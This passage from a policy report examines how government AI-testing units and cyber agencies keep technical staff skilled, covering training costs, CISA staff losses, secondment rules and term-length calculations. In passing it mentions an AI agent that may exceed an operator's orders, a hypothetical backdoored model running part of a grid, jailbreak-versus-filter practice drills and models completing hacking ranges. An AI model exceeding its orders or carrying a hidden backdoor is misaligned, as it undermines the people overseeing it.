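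Nobody has shown that the halt has harmed recruitment or skill. Two people told Transformer in July that CAISI was still testing models and doing research, which would have kept its staff in practice. Its head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who had led work on model alignment at OpenAI. AP later reported departures but did not link them to the halt, and the unit had other problems. The White House had removed one director in April, before the halt, and his replacement resigned after a few months.

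A drop in applications would also be hard to detect until CAISSI starts hiring again, because it had no open posts at the end of September. The loss of corrections from outsiders is more certain, because they can't see the work. Staff who joined in 2026 may also leave with little public evidence of what they did, although former colleagues can still recommend them.

### What publishing costs

Publishing the same number of papers takes a larger share of a small unit's working time. If one paper takes one person six months, ten papers a year would use about 5% of the working time of UK AISI's hundred technical staff, but 14% for the 36 people in the EU AI Office's safety unit. The smaller unit might do better to publish its test methods and leave full papers to university partners.

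Code needs maintenance long after its release. For September to November 2025, Arcadia expected £53,000 from UK AISI to maintain the library, enough for the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff, though it had asked for three. It estimated that it needed at least 68 hours of engineering time, apparently per week, to answer most requests promptly, and expected to have fewer than 45. Private donors gave another $50,000, which raised the three-month budget to about £90,000, enough for three staff.

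At that rate, maintaining the library properly would cost £360,000 a year, or about 0.5% of UK AISI's £66 million budget. This doesn't include work on Inspect itself, but it is cheap if it saves several teams from checking the same tests. The maintainers still found they could not keep up the quality of so many tests in one package, so on 8 May 2026 they stopped accepting code for new ones. Authors now host their own tests, and the library lists them.

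The new system makes tests easier to share and prevents an update to one test from breaking another. But the checks on new tests are fairly minimal, and most failures are only reported to users. Government staff who complained about unreliable tests may therefore have to do even more checking themselves.

Publishing test questions carries a separate risk, because developers may train on them, deliberately or by accident. If a model that can solve half the problems in a set of 100 has also memorised the answers to 20, it will score about 60% instead of 50%. An institute can reduce this risk by publishing its software and scoring methods but keeping some questions private. UK AISI does something like this with its cyber tests. Private questions get less outside scrutiny, though, so the institute should ask a few trusted partners to check them.

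Researchers and regulators may also want different tests. When Abbas and colleagues chose tests for the library, they looked for ones that were cited in research, came from a major laboratory or university, and were hard enough to distinguish the leading models. Those criteria make sense for researchers, but a regulator may need to repeat an old test after a small update, or check a cheap model that millions of people use. An enforcement decision could depend on the results, even though few journals would publish them.

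There is no good evidence that this has distorted the work of either institute. Managers could reduce the risk by choosing tests for their value to the government before deciding which results to publish. They could also give staff as much credit for repairing a widely used test as for writing a paper, so that people who want a research career have less reason to avoid repairs.

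## How cybersecurity agencies keep offensive and defensive skills current

Cybersecurity agencies publish much less of their work than UK AISI does, but they have spent far longer trying to keep technical staff current. Their staff's skills also go out of date, because a way into a network can stop working as soon as the owner fixes the flaw, and a defender who knows only last year's attacks may miss newer ones. Agencies keep skills current through live operations, exercises on simulated networks, moves between attack and defence, retesting, and part-time help from industry and reserves. The public evidence on these methods mostly covers cost and staff retention, with much less on whether the people who stay are still good at the job.

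### The cost of training an operator

US Cyber Command runs military operations on computer networks with staff from the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps. One of the jobs it considers critical is the Interactive On-Net Operator, who works directly inside a target's network. Training and certifying an operator takes between one and nearly three years and costs $220,000 to $500,000, according to *Military Cyber Personnel* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The cost range comes from military officials, and GAO could not produce an independent estimate.

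Some of the year or more it takes to train an operator is spent waiting. The Army generally requires officers to serve three times as long as their training lasted, and GAO estimated this obligation at 687 days for operator training. That implies 229 days of courses, and Army officials described long breaks between them.

When knowledge ages quickly, longer courses lose more of their value before students finish. If a course introduces material at an even pace and all of it has an 18-month half-life, a student who never revisits earlier lessons would finish a one-year course with 80% of its value, a two-year course with 65% and a three-year course with 54%. In practice, operators keep more than this because much of what they learn about operating systems and networks lasts for many years. AI testers would therefore probably benefit from learning experimental design and security first and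 the newest elicitation methods last, just before they start work.

The military protects its investment in training by requiring graduates to stay. The table shows the training cost per guaranteed year of work, which is GAO's cost range divided by the years of service each graduate owed in 2022.

| Service | Time owed after training | Training cost per guaranteed year |
|---|---|---|
| Navy and Air Force | 36 months | $73,000 to $167,000 |
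| Army, enlisted | about 29 months | $91,000 to $207,000 |
| Army, officers | about 23 months | $117,000 to $266,000 |
| Marine Corps | about 13 months | $203,000 to $462,000 |

The Army's position was worse in practice than it appears in the table. Its career counsellors struggled to apply the general rule because the official lists left out this training, and officials said officers sometimes left the military soon after finishing a year-long course. The Marine Corps had no rule, so its graduates owed only the rest of their first contract. GAO recommended that both services set clear terms, and the Defense Department agreed.

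A service obligation makes someone stay but doesn't keep her knowledge current. The Navy and Air Force therefore get good value from it only if her work during those years keeps her up to date.

In a separate report, GAO gathered data from 434 military organisations that conduct cyber operations and 70 that support them. It recommended that the Defense Department check whether the services could merge similar training courses. AI institutes are much smaller, so they have even more reason to share courses.

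### Live operations and simulated networks

Operators probably learn most of what is new on the job. If a target's defences change, an attack that worked last month fails, and the operator finds out immediately. Defenders get similar feedback when they search a network for intruders that automatic alarms have missed. Learning this way costs nothing extra, but staff see only the targets and incidents they happen to work on. They also can't experiment freely, since a careless attempt could expose a whole operation. Outsiders can't easily judge how well live work maintains skill, because the results are secret.

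For an AI tester, the closest equivalent is a test of an unreleased model. She can experiment more freely because a failed jailbreak attempt costs a few dollars and she can try again.

Exercises on simulated networks give cyber staff some of the same freedom. The best-known is Locked Shields, which NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia runs every year. National teams defend their simulated networks against live attackers. UK AISI's test network The Last Ones is a rough guide to how long a single exercise can take. It has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of a whole corporate network, and UK AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to finish them. Four exercises of that length a year would take an analyst 80 hours, or about 5% of her working time. Exercises take much longer to build than to complete, and an analyst can't repeat one because she would already know the route.

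An exercise can also measure skill directly. An agency could build a new network of similar difficulty each year, using current software and defences, and record how many steps each person completed and how long they took. Falling scores would show that skills were declining even if nobody had left.

### Rotation between attack and defence

The US National Security Agency (NSA) trains the same people in both attack and defence through its Computer Network Operations Development Program. NSA's *Development Programs* describes it as a full-time paid job for people who want to learn to protect and exploit networks, hardware and software. Participants move between assignments across the agency. Such programmes usually last three years, and the NSA still gave that length in a job notice from August 2026.

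Rotating between attacking and defending networks teaches staff what traces intruders leave and which of those traces set off alarms. Participants also do useful work from their first assignment, whereas an on-net operator may spend a year or more in training first. Sailors who join must agree to six years of active duty from the start of the programme, according to the U.S. Navy. If the programme takes three of those years, the Navy gets another three from each graduate, the same as it requires of an on-net operator.

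The article *Building Future Generations of Elite Cyber Professionals (CNODP)* calls the NSA's three-year programme "highly effective". The NSA could test this claim by giving graduates, and similar recruits who had spent the same three years in one job, an unfamiliar network to attack and defend, then comparing the results. Counting how many graduates stayed would not test the claim.

A government AI unit would find this kind of rotation harder because companies build the safeguards that its staff attack. It could still use an open-weight model for practice. One engineer would build a filter to block jailbreaks while a colleague tried to get past it, and then they would swap roles. Moving people between teams would take more time. If each move takes a month of settling in, rotating every six months uses a sixth of everyone's time. In the AI Office's safety unit of 36, that would be equivalent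 to losing six people, or three with one move a year.

### Requalification

Military staff who join Cyber Command must meet shared standards for their job before they count as fully qualified. GAO found that this can take 18 months or more after they arrive. Some organisations require staff to requalify later, because passing once shows only that they could do the job at that time.

Civilian security certificates can require little work to renew. The CISSP, which is widely held, lasts three years. Holders usually renew it with 120 credits, at roughly one credit per hour of study or other professional activity. That is about 40 hours a year, or one working week, far less than an AI tester would need. Credits are also weak evidence of skill, since someone can sit through a course and learn little.

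Renewing certificates every few years also suits AI badly because skills go out of date suddenly. A tester who earned a three-year certificate in summer 2024 would hold it until summer 2027, even though reasoning models and agents had changed most of her job. An institute could instead retest people whenever a new kind of model arrives. It might give a tester a current model and a harness with a hidden fault, such as one that drops the model's reasoning between steps, and ask her to explain the low score. Unlike a certificate renewal, this would show whether she could still do part of the job.

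### Part-time placements and reserves

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gets some of its up-to-date knowledge from people who keep their industry jobs. Under its Industry 100 scheme, specialists from companies work at the centre between one day a month and one day a week, while their employers continue to pay them. All need a security clearance. According to NCSC's *Industry 100*, the scheme had a record 160 participants in October 2025, including 43 who had joined that year. VOA reported that the original plan was to have 100 by the end of the 2017–18 financial year.

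The scheme's 160 participants attend only part-time. They would do the work of about nine full-time staff if they all came one day a month, or about 33 if they all came one day a week. That is still a lot of expertise for an agency that pays none of their salaries.

NCSC says its staff rated over 80% of participants as valuable, highly valuable or indispensable. These ratings are encouraging but weak evidence, because the staff who hosted the participants had chosen to take part and all three categories are positive. The ratings also measure what the visitors contributed, not what the hosts learned, which is what would need measuring if the scheme were meant to keep permanent staff current.

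The part-time arrangement suits a fast-moving field because a specialist who comes in every week can keep bringing what she has just learned elsewhere, whereas a full-time hire's outside knowledge starts to age on her first day. An AI institute would probably need weekly visits, since someone who came once a month might miss a model's entire pre-release test.

Reserves also rely on people whose main job is elsewhere. Most members of the US National Guard, which has its own cyber units, serve one weekend a month and about two weeks a year, or just under 40 days. Estonia's Cyber Defence League consists of volunteers who bring skills from their civilian jobs, so the state spends little on training but depends on a strong technology sector. Many Israeli reservists learned their skills as conscripts in military intelligence units, so they need less introduction when they return. Israel then relies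 on their civilian work to keep those skills current.

Both kinds of reserve can fail when a government needs them most, because reservists' employers may need them just as urgently after a large cyber-attack. An AI reserve, which some people have proposed, would have the same problem if a dangerous flaw appeared in a widely used model.

### Evidence that people stayed

The military's figures on bonuses and staffing are about retention. GAO reported that the services spent at least $160 million a year on retention bonuses for cyber staff from 2017 to 2021. The 2021 amounts it lists for individual services add up to no more than about $61 million, so the annual total probably covers more jobs.

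The Army paid $2.9 million in bonuses to 100 cyber operations specialists in 2017 and $3.5 million to 72 in 2021, so the average bonus rose from $29,000 to almost $49,000. Fewer specialists may have taken bonuses because private employers had raised their offers too, or because fewer were due to re-enlist, so the figures don't prove that the bonuses failed.

Bonuses can still cost much less than training a replacement. Army officials told GAO that replacing a specialist qualified as an on-net operator costs about $400,000, while the retention bonus is $92,000 over six years. Paying the bonus to 100 operators costs $9.2 million, the same as replacing 23 of them, so it pays for itself if at least 23 would otherwise have left. But this calculation treats an operator in her sixth year as equal to a newly trained one, when she may be much better because of her experience or may have fallen behind.

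Staffing figures can also hide missing skills. In 2021 the Army had filled 98% of its posts for cyber operations specialists, who can do eight different jobs at Cyber Command. Officials there said three of those jobs, all highly valued, were critically short of staff. Only the Navy tracked its people by the job they were qualified to do. An AI institute with a hundred technical staff could have the same problem if only three knew how to build a harness.

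In 2017, GAO recommended that the Defense Department measure whether its special payments used money efficiently. By 2022 the department had not done so, and the services generally judged the payments by whether they met their staffing targets. An agency that judges payments this way could pay to keep people whose skills it no longer needs.

### Two pay schemes that went wrong

The Department of Homeland Security had more freedom than most agencies to pay for skill. In 2014 Congress authorised it to set up the Cybersecurity Talent Management System, a special scheme for hiring cyber staff, and the department launched it in November 2021 (Hysen, 2024). In written testimony to Congress, Hysen, then the department's chief information officer, called the system one of its "most innovative and successful tools".

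By June 2024 the system had led to 345 job offers and 189 people on the job, according to Government Executive's *DHS cyber hiring program got off on the wrong foot, CIO says* (2024). FEDagent's *DHS Hiring Practices Undermine Law Enforcement Staffing Surge* reports that the department's inspector general later compared the several hundred people hired with an original estimate of 2,000. Hysen admitted that hiring had been slower than expected.

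ExecutiveGov's *DHS CIO Eric Hysen Aims to Grow Cybersecurity Hiring Program* reported a two-year retention rate of 94% among the program's hires. That is a good result, but by mid-2024 only people hired in the program's first months could have stayed for two years. The rate also doesn't measure whether they kept their skills.

The other scheme was meant to retain staff at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of Homeland Security that defends civilian government networks. CISA is separate from CAISI, the AI testing centre. MeriTalk reported that eligible staff received an extra 10% of their pay for working in certain jobs, or 20% to 25% for unusual skills. The higher rate depended partly on certificates, so it was at least meant to reward knowledge.

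CISA spent more than $138 million on these payments from 2020 to 2024. Auditors could not trace all of the money because the personnel office had kept no records of who received what, according to The Record's *DHS inspector general*. Geller reported in *CISA audit sparks debate about cybersecurity pay incentives* that hundreds of recipients didn't qualify. CISA staff told Geller that the audit lacked context and that they feared the administration would use it to end a program they considered vital.

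The administration ended the incentive payments even though CISA had carried out seven of the auditors' eight recommendations, according to TechRadar's *CISA blasted by US watchdog for wasting funds*. Bloomberg Government's *US Slashes Pay Incentives at Already Weakened Cyber Agency* reported in December 2025 that nearly half of CISA's employees had received them. An institute that wants to pay extra for rare skills should therefore keep a simple record of who gets the money and for which skill, and check every year that each recipient still has that skill.

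### CISA's staff losses

CISA's workforce fell from about 3,300 employees in January 2025 to 2,540 that May and 2,389 by March 2026, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Loses Workers as DHS Shutdown Drags On, Acting Director Says*. That is a 28% drop, slightly less than the one-third that politicians and the press usually quote. Some employees lost their jobs, while others resigned, retired early or accepted payments to leave.

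The US cybersecurity agency lost recent knowledge and long experience at the same time. *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing* (Bhakta, 2026) reports that the cuts to probationary staff, who are mostly new to their jobs, included members of the red teams that test networks by attacking them. These staff would have been among those who had most recently worked or studied outside the agency. Virtually all senior officials had also left by mid-2025, according to an internal memo cited in IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*. CyberScoop's *Across party lines and industry, the verdict is the same* reports that whole teams disappeared.

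A government shutdown in early 2026 made things worse. Only about 40% of CISA's staff could work, so the rest lost more than five weeks of practice. People forget little in a break that short, but resignations were a more serious problem. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, told Congress that six highly technical experts had given notice on a single day, and the agency lost any knowledge they had not passed on to colleagues.

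By November 2026 the agency was growing again. It had added more than 200 people and expected to add over 400 more, IBTimes UK reported. In September, however, about 250 recruits had been waiting for security clearances. The White House had also proposed a 2027 budget that would cut around 900 jobs, according to ITPro's *US lawmakers say CISA cuts raise ‘serious concerns’*. Skilled engineers with other offers might hesitate to join while the proposed cuts exceeded the planned hiring.

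CISA could rebuild its headcount without recovering its skills. In August, Democratic members of Congress asked GAO to study the effects of the cuts. *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026) reports that they said little was known about how the agency had replaced the knowledge it lost. David Stern, the driving force behind CISA's programme for warning organisations about ransomware, was among those who left. Even once his post is filled, his successor may need years to gain the same trust and experience.

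### AI takes over part of the work

AI can now do some of the tasks that agencies spend years training people to do. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of UK AISI's expert-level hacking exercises. UK AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time in April 2026, when a student who had started a two-year course in April 2025 would have been halfway through.

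Mythos Preview also finished The Last Ones, the 32-step network attack, in three of ten attempts. A newer version finished it in six of ten in May, The Decoder reported in *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. With so few attempts, two equally good versions would show a gap at least that large more than a third of the time, so the increase is weak evidence of improvement. The newer version also completed another network, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, according to UK AISI. That is better evidence, because no model had finished that network before.

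Both networks were small and undefended, and the model started inside them. The results therefore showed that a model could link many known steps into a complete attack, but not that it could break in from outside or hide from an alert defender. Models have kept improving, and by December GPT-6.2 Astra had solved a harder UK AISI test.

The ability to carry out a long series of routine steps is probably losing value fastest. An operator who directs an AI agent still has to choose the target, limit what the agent may do, and recognise when it has misread the network or exceeded its orders. She can't do this well without having attacked networks herself. Agencies may therefore need to keep some exercises free of AI tools, even once staff always use them in real operations.

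AI could also reduce the expert time that exercises require. UK AISI estimates that an attack on The Last Ones takes a human expert 20 hours, so ten attacks would take 200. If a model plays the attacker, those experts are free for other work and defenders can practise far more often. The organisers would have to vary the attackers, since a team that only faced one model might just learn that model's usual tactics.

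As AI agents take on more of this work, cyber staff and AI testers will need more of the same skills. Both have to read long records of what an agent did and judge whether its apparent successes were real. Bhakta reported that CISA has already begun to build a classified system for deciding which AI models are powerful enough to need government scrutiny. It began this work while still short of the red-team members it had lost.

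### How far the comparison holds

Cyber agencies can offer their staff work that no company can, because they have legal authority to enter foreign networks and hold classified knowledge of targets and other states' methods. An operator who wants to do this work has to stay in government or come back to it. In AI, companies have the equivalent advantage, because they own the frontier models and employ the people who train them. A government tester who wants to know how developers build the next model has a good reason to leave.

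Cyber agencies and government AI testers differ less than they first appear to. Cyber agencies also depend on companies, which write most of the software that the agencies attack and defend, and NCSC created Industry 100 because it lacked some of the companies' expertise. Government AI testers see things that company engineers usually can't. UK AISI and CAISI have tested unreleased models from several rival developers, while an engineer at one developer normally sees only her own company's. Testers with a security clearance can also combine what they learn about a model with secret information about who might misuse it. Plenty of this work gives staff a reason to stay even if their institute can't match company pay.

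Long training followed by years of compulsory service suits the military better than it would suit an AI institute. An AI tester who spent three years of compulsory service away from new models would be of little use by the end. Practical retests and part-time placements should be easier for an AI institute to adopt, although it may also test the models of a company that lends it a specialist.

One clear advantage for AI testers is that practice costs them much less. For the price of training one on-net operator, an institute could buy between 22,000 and 50,000 attempts at UK AISI's cyber tasks, at an average of $10 each. Most units would run out of staff time to read the transcripts long before they spent that much.

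## Secondments, fixed terms and reserves of outside experts

A unit without enough staff time can bring in outside experts. An engineer who has just spent a year at an AI company or a university brings recent knowledge that permanent staff might need months to acquire. She may come on secondment, a temporary placement after which she returns to her employer, or take a fixed-term government post. Other experts advise part-time, work under contract or agree to help in an emergency. Each arrangement has different rules, and the main US law on secondment excludes the companies that build most frontier models.

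### American rules for temporary staff

*Building AI Surge Capacity*, a 2025 report from the Institute for Law & AI, compares the ways the US government can bring in outside experts in an emergency. The same rules apply to routine testing.

Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA), an agency can borrow someone from a university, a nonprofit or a federally funded research centre if she has worked there for at least 90 days. She may lead a project but can't supervise federal employees. The agency and her employer negotiate who pays her, so she could cost the agency nothing. After four years in a row, she must return to her employer for at least 12 months.

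The Act excludes for-profit companies, including public benefit corporations such as Anthropic. The Commerce Department's testing centre could probably borrow an evaluator from the nonprofit METR, but not an engineer who trains models at Anthropic. OpenAI's position is unclear because it has both nonprofit and for-profit parts. The Act also lets agencies send staff out, so a government tester could spend a year at a university or a nonprofit. She would probably learn new evaluation methods there, but much less about how companies are training their next models.

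With Congress's authorisation, agencies can hire experts and consultants from anywhere, including AI companies. But consultants may not do the work of regular employees or fill in during staff shortages. Commerce Department staff already test safeguards and build evaluations, so the rule would probably bar consultants from those tasks, which are where the unit most needs help. Consultants could still tell the team that the token limits in a test were out of date and leave employees to rerun it.

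Schedule A, a set of exceptions to competitive hiring, puts fewer limits on the kind of work people can be hired to do. One exception lets agencies fill any critical hiring need, but for no more than 60 days in a year. Another allows exchange programmes with industry, which come closest to a secondment from an AI company. An agency would have to set up such a programme first and pay the participants itself. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, can add new exceptions without asking Congress.

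| Route | Who can come | Longest stay | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPA assignment | Staff of universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centres | Two years, plus one extension of up to two | Negotiable |
| Expert or consultant | Anyone | No limit for occasional work, two years for more than half-time work | The agency, unless she waives her pay |
| Schedule A, critical need | Anyone | 60 days in any 12 months | The agency |
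| Schedule A, academics | University and college faculty | 130 working days a year | The agency |
| Schedule A, exchange programme | People who meet the programme's criteria | Four years | The agency |

These routes are faster than ordinary federal hiring, but they routinely take three to six months. An IPA assignment can take up to a year, partly because lawyers on both sides have to agree on the terms. A candidate who keeps working at an AI company during the wait stays current, but the unit goes without her help for those months.

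Agencies may also have little experience with these routes. The Institute cites an audit in which the Federal Trade Commission's inspector general found no documented process for identifying or recruiting unpaid experts. The commission had nine such positions in 2021.

Contracting with a company avoids some of the hiring rules, but choosing a supplier can take up to two years. If knowledge has an 18-month half-life, requirements written at the start would lose 60% of their value over two years. An umbrella contract, under which the agency orders work as it needs it, cuts the wait to between a few weeks and two months, though setting one up takes several months or more. The agency also needs staff who can judge the contractor's work and propose alternatives, so a unit that has lost its own experts can't safely replace them all with contractors.

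CAISI planned to use several of these routes. In December 2025, NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invited outside experts to apply for federal jobs, guest researcher arrangements and collaborations through nonprofits.

### Pay and secondments in Britain

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also takes secondees and consultants, whose benefits may differ from its employees'. Most of its offers to technical staff are between £65,000 and £145,000 a year, according to its *Expression of Interest*, a recruitment notice for research on controlling AI agents. Nearly half of the £145,000 is a technical allowance on top of the civil-service base of £74,605. The institute also pays 28.97% of the base salary into the employee's pension, which brings the total to about £166,600.

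That is about $224,000 at the exchange rate used for the budgets above. It is still below the base pay for senior technical roles in leading AI companies' European offices, which ranges from $241,000 to $422,000. Companies may also add shares and bonuses. The Institute for Law & AI reported in 2025 that top researchers at frontier companies could earn seven- or even eight-figure packages.

An engineer may accept this loss for a short time but not for a whole career. Moving from one of those senior company jobs to UK AISI's top salary, about $195,000 before the pension, would cost her between $93,000 and $455,000 in base pay over two years, and between $232,000 and $1.1 million over five. A fixed term can therefore attract people who would never apply for a permanent post, whatever its effect on their knowledge.

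If a company keeps paying an expert during a secondment to government, as employers do under NCSC's Industry 100 scheme, she loses no income and the government gets someone it could not afford to hire. But she has a conflict of interest if she works on her employer's models or a competitor's.

Pay is only part of the difficulty. In GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, Peter Wallich, a former senior adviser at UK AISI, also blamed rigid promotion structures. He said name-blind recruitment and standard interview panels could make it harder to recognise unusual technical talent. UK AISI has tried a faster process called "Class Approvals", which keeps the interviews and oversight. Wallich thinks UK AISI's mission still attracts strong experts.

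The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) can recruit from almost any country for technical roles and sponsor visas, an advantage over American posts that require a security clearance. But the standard British clearance usually requires at least two years of recent residence in the UK, according to its *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*. An engineer who moved from California for a two-year term could do only unclassified work until she became eligible for clearance, which might not happen until she was due to leave.

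### What the US Tech Force has done

The US government launched a much larger fixed-term scheme, the Tech Force, in December 2025. OPM wanted to hire 1,000 people, mostly early in their careers, by the end of March 2026, on salaries of about $130,000 to $195,000, according to Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025). The jobs last two years. OPM named 29 companies as its first partners, including OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and xAI.

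The target was high compared with earlier schemes. The Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force* notes that the previous administration's AI Talent Surge hired around 250 people in a year, and the U.S. Digital Corps had 70 fellows in its 2024 group.

The Tech Force missed its deadline by a wide margin. Agencies received the first two lists of candidates, for software and data engineering, only in March, according to Federal News Network's *OPM releases first round of Tech Force candidates* (2026). By late May, five months after its launch, the scheme had hired about 200 of its planned 1,000 people, according to FedScoop's *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program* (2026). Nextgov's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026) reported that month that only ten had been onboarded. Both figures can be right, because a recruit may accept an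 offer weeks before starting work.

A shortage of candidates doesn't seem to have been the main problem. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, told agencies on 2 June that 1,829 qualified technology candidates were available, though some came from other schemes (*Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions*, Kupor, 2026). He told Nextgov that federal hiring was a "heavyweight process" and that personnel officials had been confused about how some of the usual rules applied, such as the priority for laid-off federal employees.

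The scheme may not help AI testers much even if hiring speeds up. Early-career software engineers could help build harnesses and maintain testing tools, but few will have worked on frontier models. A two-year appointment keeps a unit current only if the appointee has recent knowledge that the unit needs.

### How long a term should last

The longer a borrowed expert stays, the more of her time goes into useful work instead of settling in, but the older her outside knowledge becomes. A simple calculation can balance the two. Suppose she arrives fully current, learns nothing new, and needs six months to become useful. Her average useful knowledge over a term of T years is the total from month six to the end, divided by the whole term:

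A(T) = (1/T) · ∫ K(t) dt, from t = 0.5 to t = T

K(t) is the share of her knowledge left after t years, from the earlier half-life formula. If none of it is durable and the half-life is h years, this becomes:

A(T) = h / (T · ln 2) · (2^(−0.5/h) − 2^(−T/h))

With an 18-month half-life and a two-year term, h / ln 2 is 2.164 and the difference in the brackets is 0.397. Multiplying them gives 0.859, and dividing by two years gives an average of 43%. The table shows results for other terms and assumptions.

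| Term | Nothing durable | Half durable | Nothing durable, post empty for six months after each term | All knowledge kept current |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 35% | 43% | 24% | 50% |
| 2 years | 43% | 59% | 34% | 75% |
| 3 years | 39% | 61% | 34% | 83% |
| 4 years | 34% | 61% | 31% | 88% |
| 5 years | 30% | 60% | 27% | 90% |

If none of the expert's knowledge is durable, the best term is about 22 months. If half of it is durable, the best term is a little over three years, but the exact length hardly matters, because every term from two to five years gives an average of about 60%. One year is too short in either case, because she spends half of it settling in.

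Shortening the settling-in period would help more than finding the ideal length of term. If an outside expert became useful after two months, perhaps because she already knew the unit's testing software, the best term assuming none of her knowledge is durable would fall to just under a year, and the average would rise to 64%. Shared tools such as Inspect can help with this, because she may have used them before she arrives.

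These results assume that she learns nothing, which is unrealistic for someone who tests new models every month. Steady learning has the same effect in the formula as durable knowledge, because both set a level below which her expertise doesn't fall. As calculated earlier, a tester with no durable knowledge and ten weeks of study a year would settle at a little over 40% of her original stock. Her best term would then be nearly three years, with an average of 58%.

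If she studies enough to settle above about 77% of her original level, a longer term always gives a higher average, so there is no case for a fixed term. That takes about 19 weeks of study a year if none of her knowledge is durable, but about seven if half of it is. Someone who runs tests and reads current research as part of her job could plausibly manage seven weeks. An official who only writes advice might not, so a two-year limit for everyone would suit the adviser better than the tester.

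DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, usually appoints its programme managers for three to five years. The calculation supports terms of that length for people with a good deal of durable knowledge. But DARPA's managers mostly fund outside researchers, who retain much of the detailed technical knowledge when a manager leaves. A testing unit that lost the person who built its test harness would have no outside group like this to rely on.

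Many of the scientists who run grant programmes at the US National Science Foundation are on loan from universities, often under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. They bring recent knowledge of their fields, while permanent staff know the procedures and the history of each programme. An AI institute could divide its work in a similar way, with permanent engineers maintaining the evaluation harnesses and visitors bringing new methods. Borrowing scientists can be expensive, however, because the agency may have to cover a university salary higher than its own pay scale.

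### The price of turnover

A unit of 36 people, the size of the EU AI Office's safety unit, would need 18 recruits a year if staff served two-year terms. If each recruit took six months to become useful, nine people would be settling in at any time. With five-year terms, the unit would need about seven recruits a year, and three or four people would be settling in. A unit that hired as slowly as the Tech Force would struggle to keep its posts filled if terms lasted two years. The table shows that if each post stays empty for six months after a term, the average for one-year terms falls by a third, and the best term length rises from 22 months to almost two and a half years.

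When someone leaves, the team also loses knowledge that a successor can't easily find in the files, such as why the team rejected a task or which harness settings once caused a false result. A four-week overlap between the two employees would help. It would add about 4% to the salary cost of a two-year term and 1.5% to that of a five-year term, which is cheap if it prevents even one failed evaluation.

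Repeated security checks cost little but cause long delays. A first Top Secret clearance costs the US government more than $5,000, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Over ten years, ten posts with two-year terms would need 50 clearances, or at least $250,000, while five-year terms would need 20, or at least $100,000. But a clearance with access to the most closely held intelligence takes at least six months and often a year or more. Someone on a two-year term whose check begins on her first day and takes a year can't do the classified part of her job for half the term.

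Starting an expert's security check before she leaves her old job would avoid most of the wait for clearance. Agencies can also grant interim clearances, though some restrict them so heavily that they are of little use. Even people who already hold a clearance may wait weeks or months for a new agency to accept it.

CAISI has also had short-lived leaders. Chris Fall became its director in April 2026 and resigned in July, according to Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns*. A Commerce Department official told Axios that the appointment was always meant to be temporary. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* describes his departure as the second change of leadership in three months, after the White House removed Collin Burns over his past work for Anthropic. Arvind Raman, sworn in as NIST's director on 30 June, then became acting head of CAISI too.

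If a new director also needs six months to become useful, Fall left halfway through them. He had been an Energy Department official, so he may have needed less time to learn how government works. But CAISI's access to unreleased models depended on voluntary agreements, and companies had to deal with a third leader within a few months. A planned temporary appointment may be reasonable while officials look for a permanent director, but it gives staff and companies little idea of what the unit will do next.

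Newcomers can also be the first to lose their jobs, and a unit that relies on a steady supply of new people will always have many on probation. In February 2025 the US government planned to dismiss 497 NIST staff who were on probation because they had recently been hired or promoted. Frazier (2025), in *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain*, warned that the cuts would weaken the AI Safety Institute and make other experts reluctant to join. He wrote before the full effect was known, so his article is evidence of the risk rather than of how many testers left.

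The public evidence on how long AI testers stay consists mostly of individual departures, which don't give an average length of stay. UK AISI's careers page describes Geoffrey Irving as its former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as its former research director. The Homeland Security Department hired about 50 people for its AI Corps in 2024, and the Institute for Law & AI reported the next year that a number of them had resigned or accepted the government's offer to leave.

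An average length of service would be misleading anyway, because UK AISI dates only from 2023 and its staff would have served only a short time even if nobody had left. A better measure is the share of each year's recruits who are still there after one, two and three years. Institutes could publish it separately for secondees and permanent staff, and report how many leavers left government and how many moved to another department.

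### A reserve for emergencies

The Institute for Law & AI's main proposal is a national AI reserve corps of outside experts whom the government would vet in advance and could call up within days. It might need them if someone stole the weights of a frontier model, for example, or if a model that ran part of the electricity grid contained a hidden backdoor. CAISI had just over 20 staff when the Institute wrote its report, too few to investigate a large incident while continuing routine testing.

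Reservists would keep their ordinary jobs and serve as special government employees, a status for people who expect to work no more than 130 days a year. Unlike most federal employees, they can keep their company salary while working for the government. The conflict-of-interest rules are also somewhat looser for them, though the main criminal prohibitions still apply.

The plan has two advantages over fixed terms for keeping knowledge current. Reservists keep learning at companies and universities, at no cost to the government. They also get their clearances before an emergency, so the long wait for them doesn't delay the response.

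The direct costs would be modest. If 100 reservists attended two three-day exercises a year at the top federal consultant rate of about $630 a day, their pay would come to roughly $380,000 a year. First-time Top Secret clearances would add at least $500,000 at the start. The first-year total, excluding travel and an office to run the scheme, would be nearly 9% of the Commerce Department testing centre's $10 million annual allocation.

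Getting people to come when called would be harder. If an AI company's model caused the emergency, the company would need its best engineers at the same time as the government did. Cyber reserves have the same problem. Universities could also recall their staff, since a lending institution can end an IPA assignment at any time. Many researchers at frontier companies are foreign nationals, who can't normally get the clearances that classified work requires.

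Former officials told the Institute that civilian reserves are especially likely to coordinate poorly, because their members come from different organisations and have rarely worked together. The Institute therefore recommends regular joint exercises, perhaps twice a year and alongside large AI conferences that many reservists would attend anyway. Several researchers at frontier companies said they would be less willing to join a reserve run by the Homeland Security Department. NIST, another possible host, has the relevant experts but little experience of emergencies.

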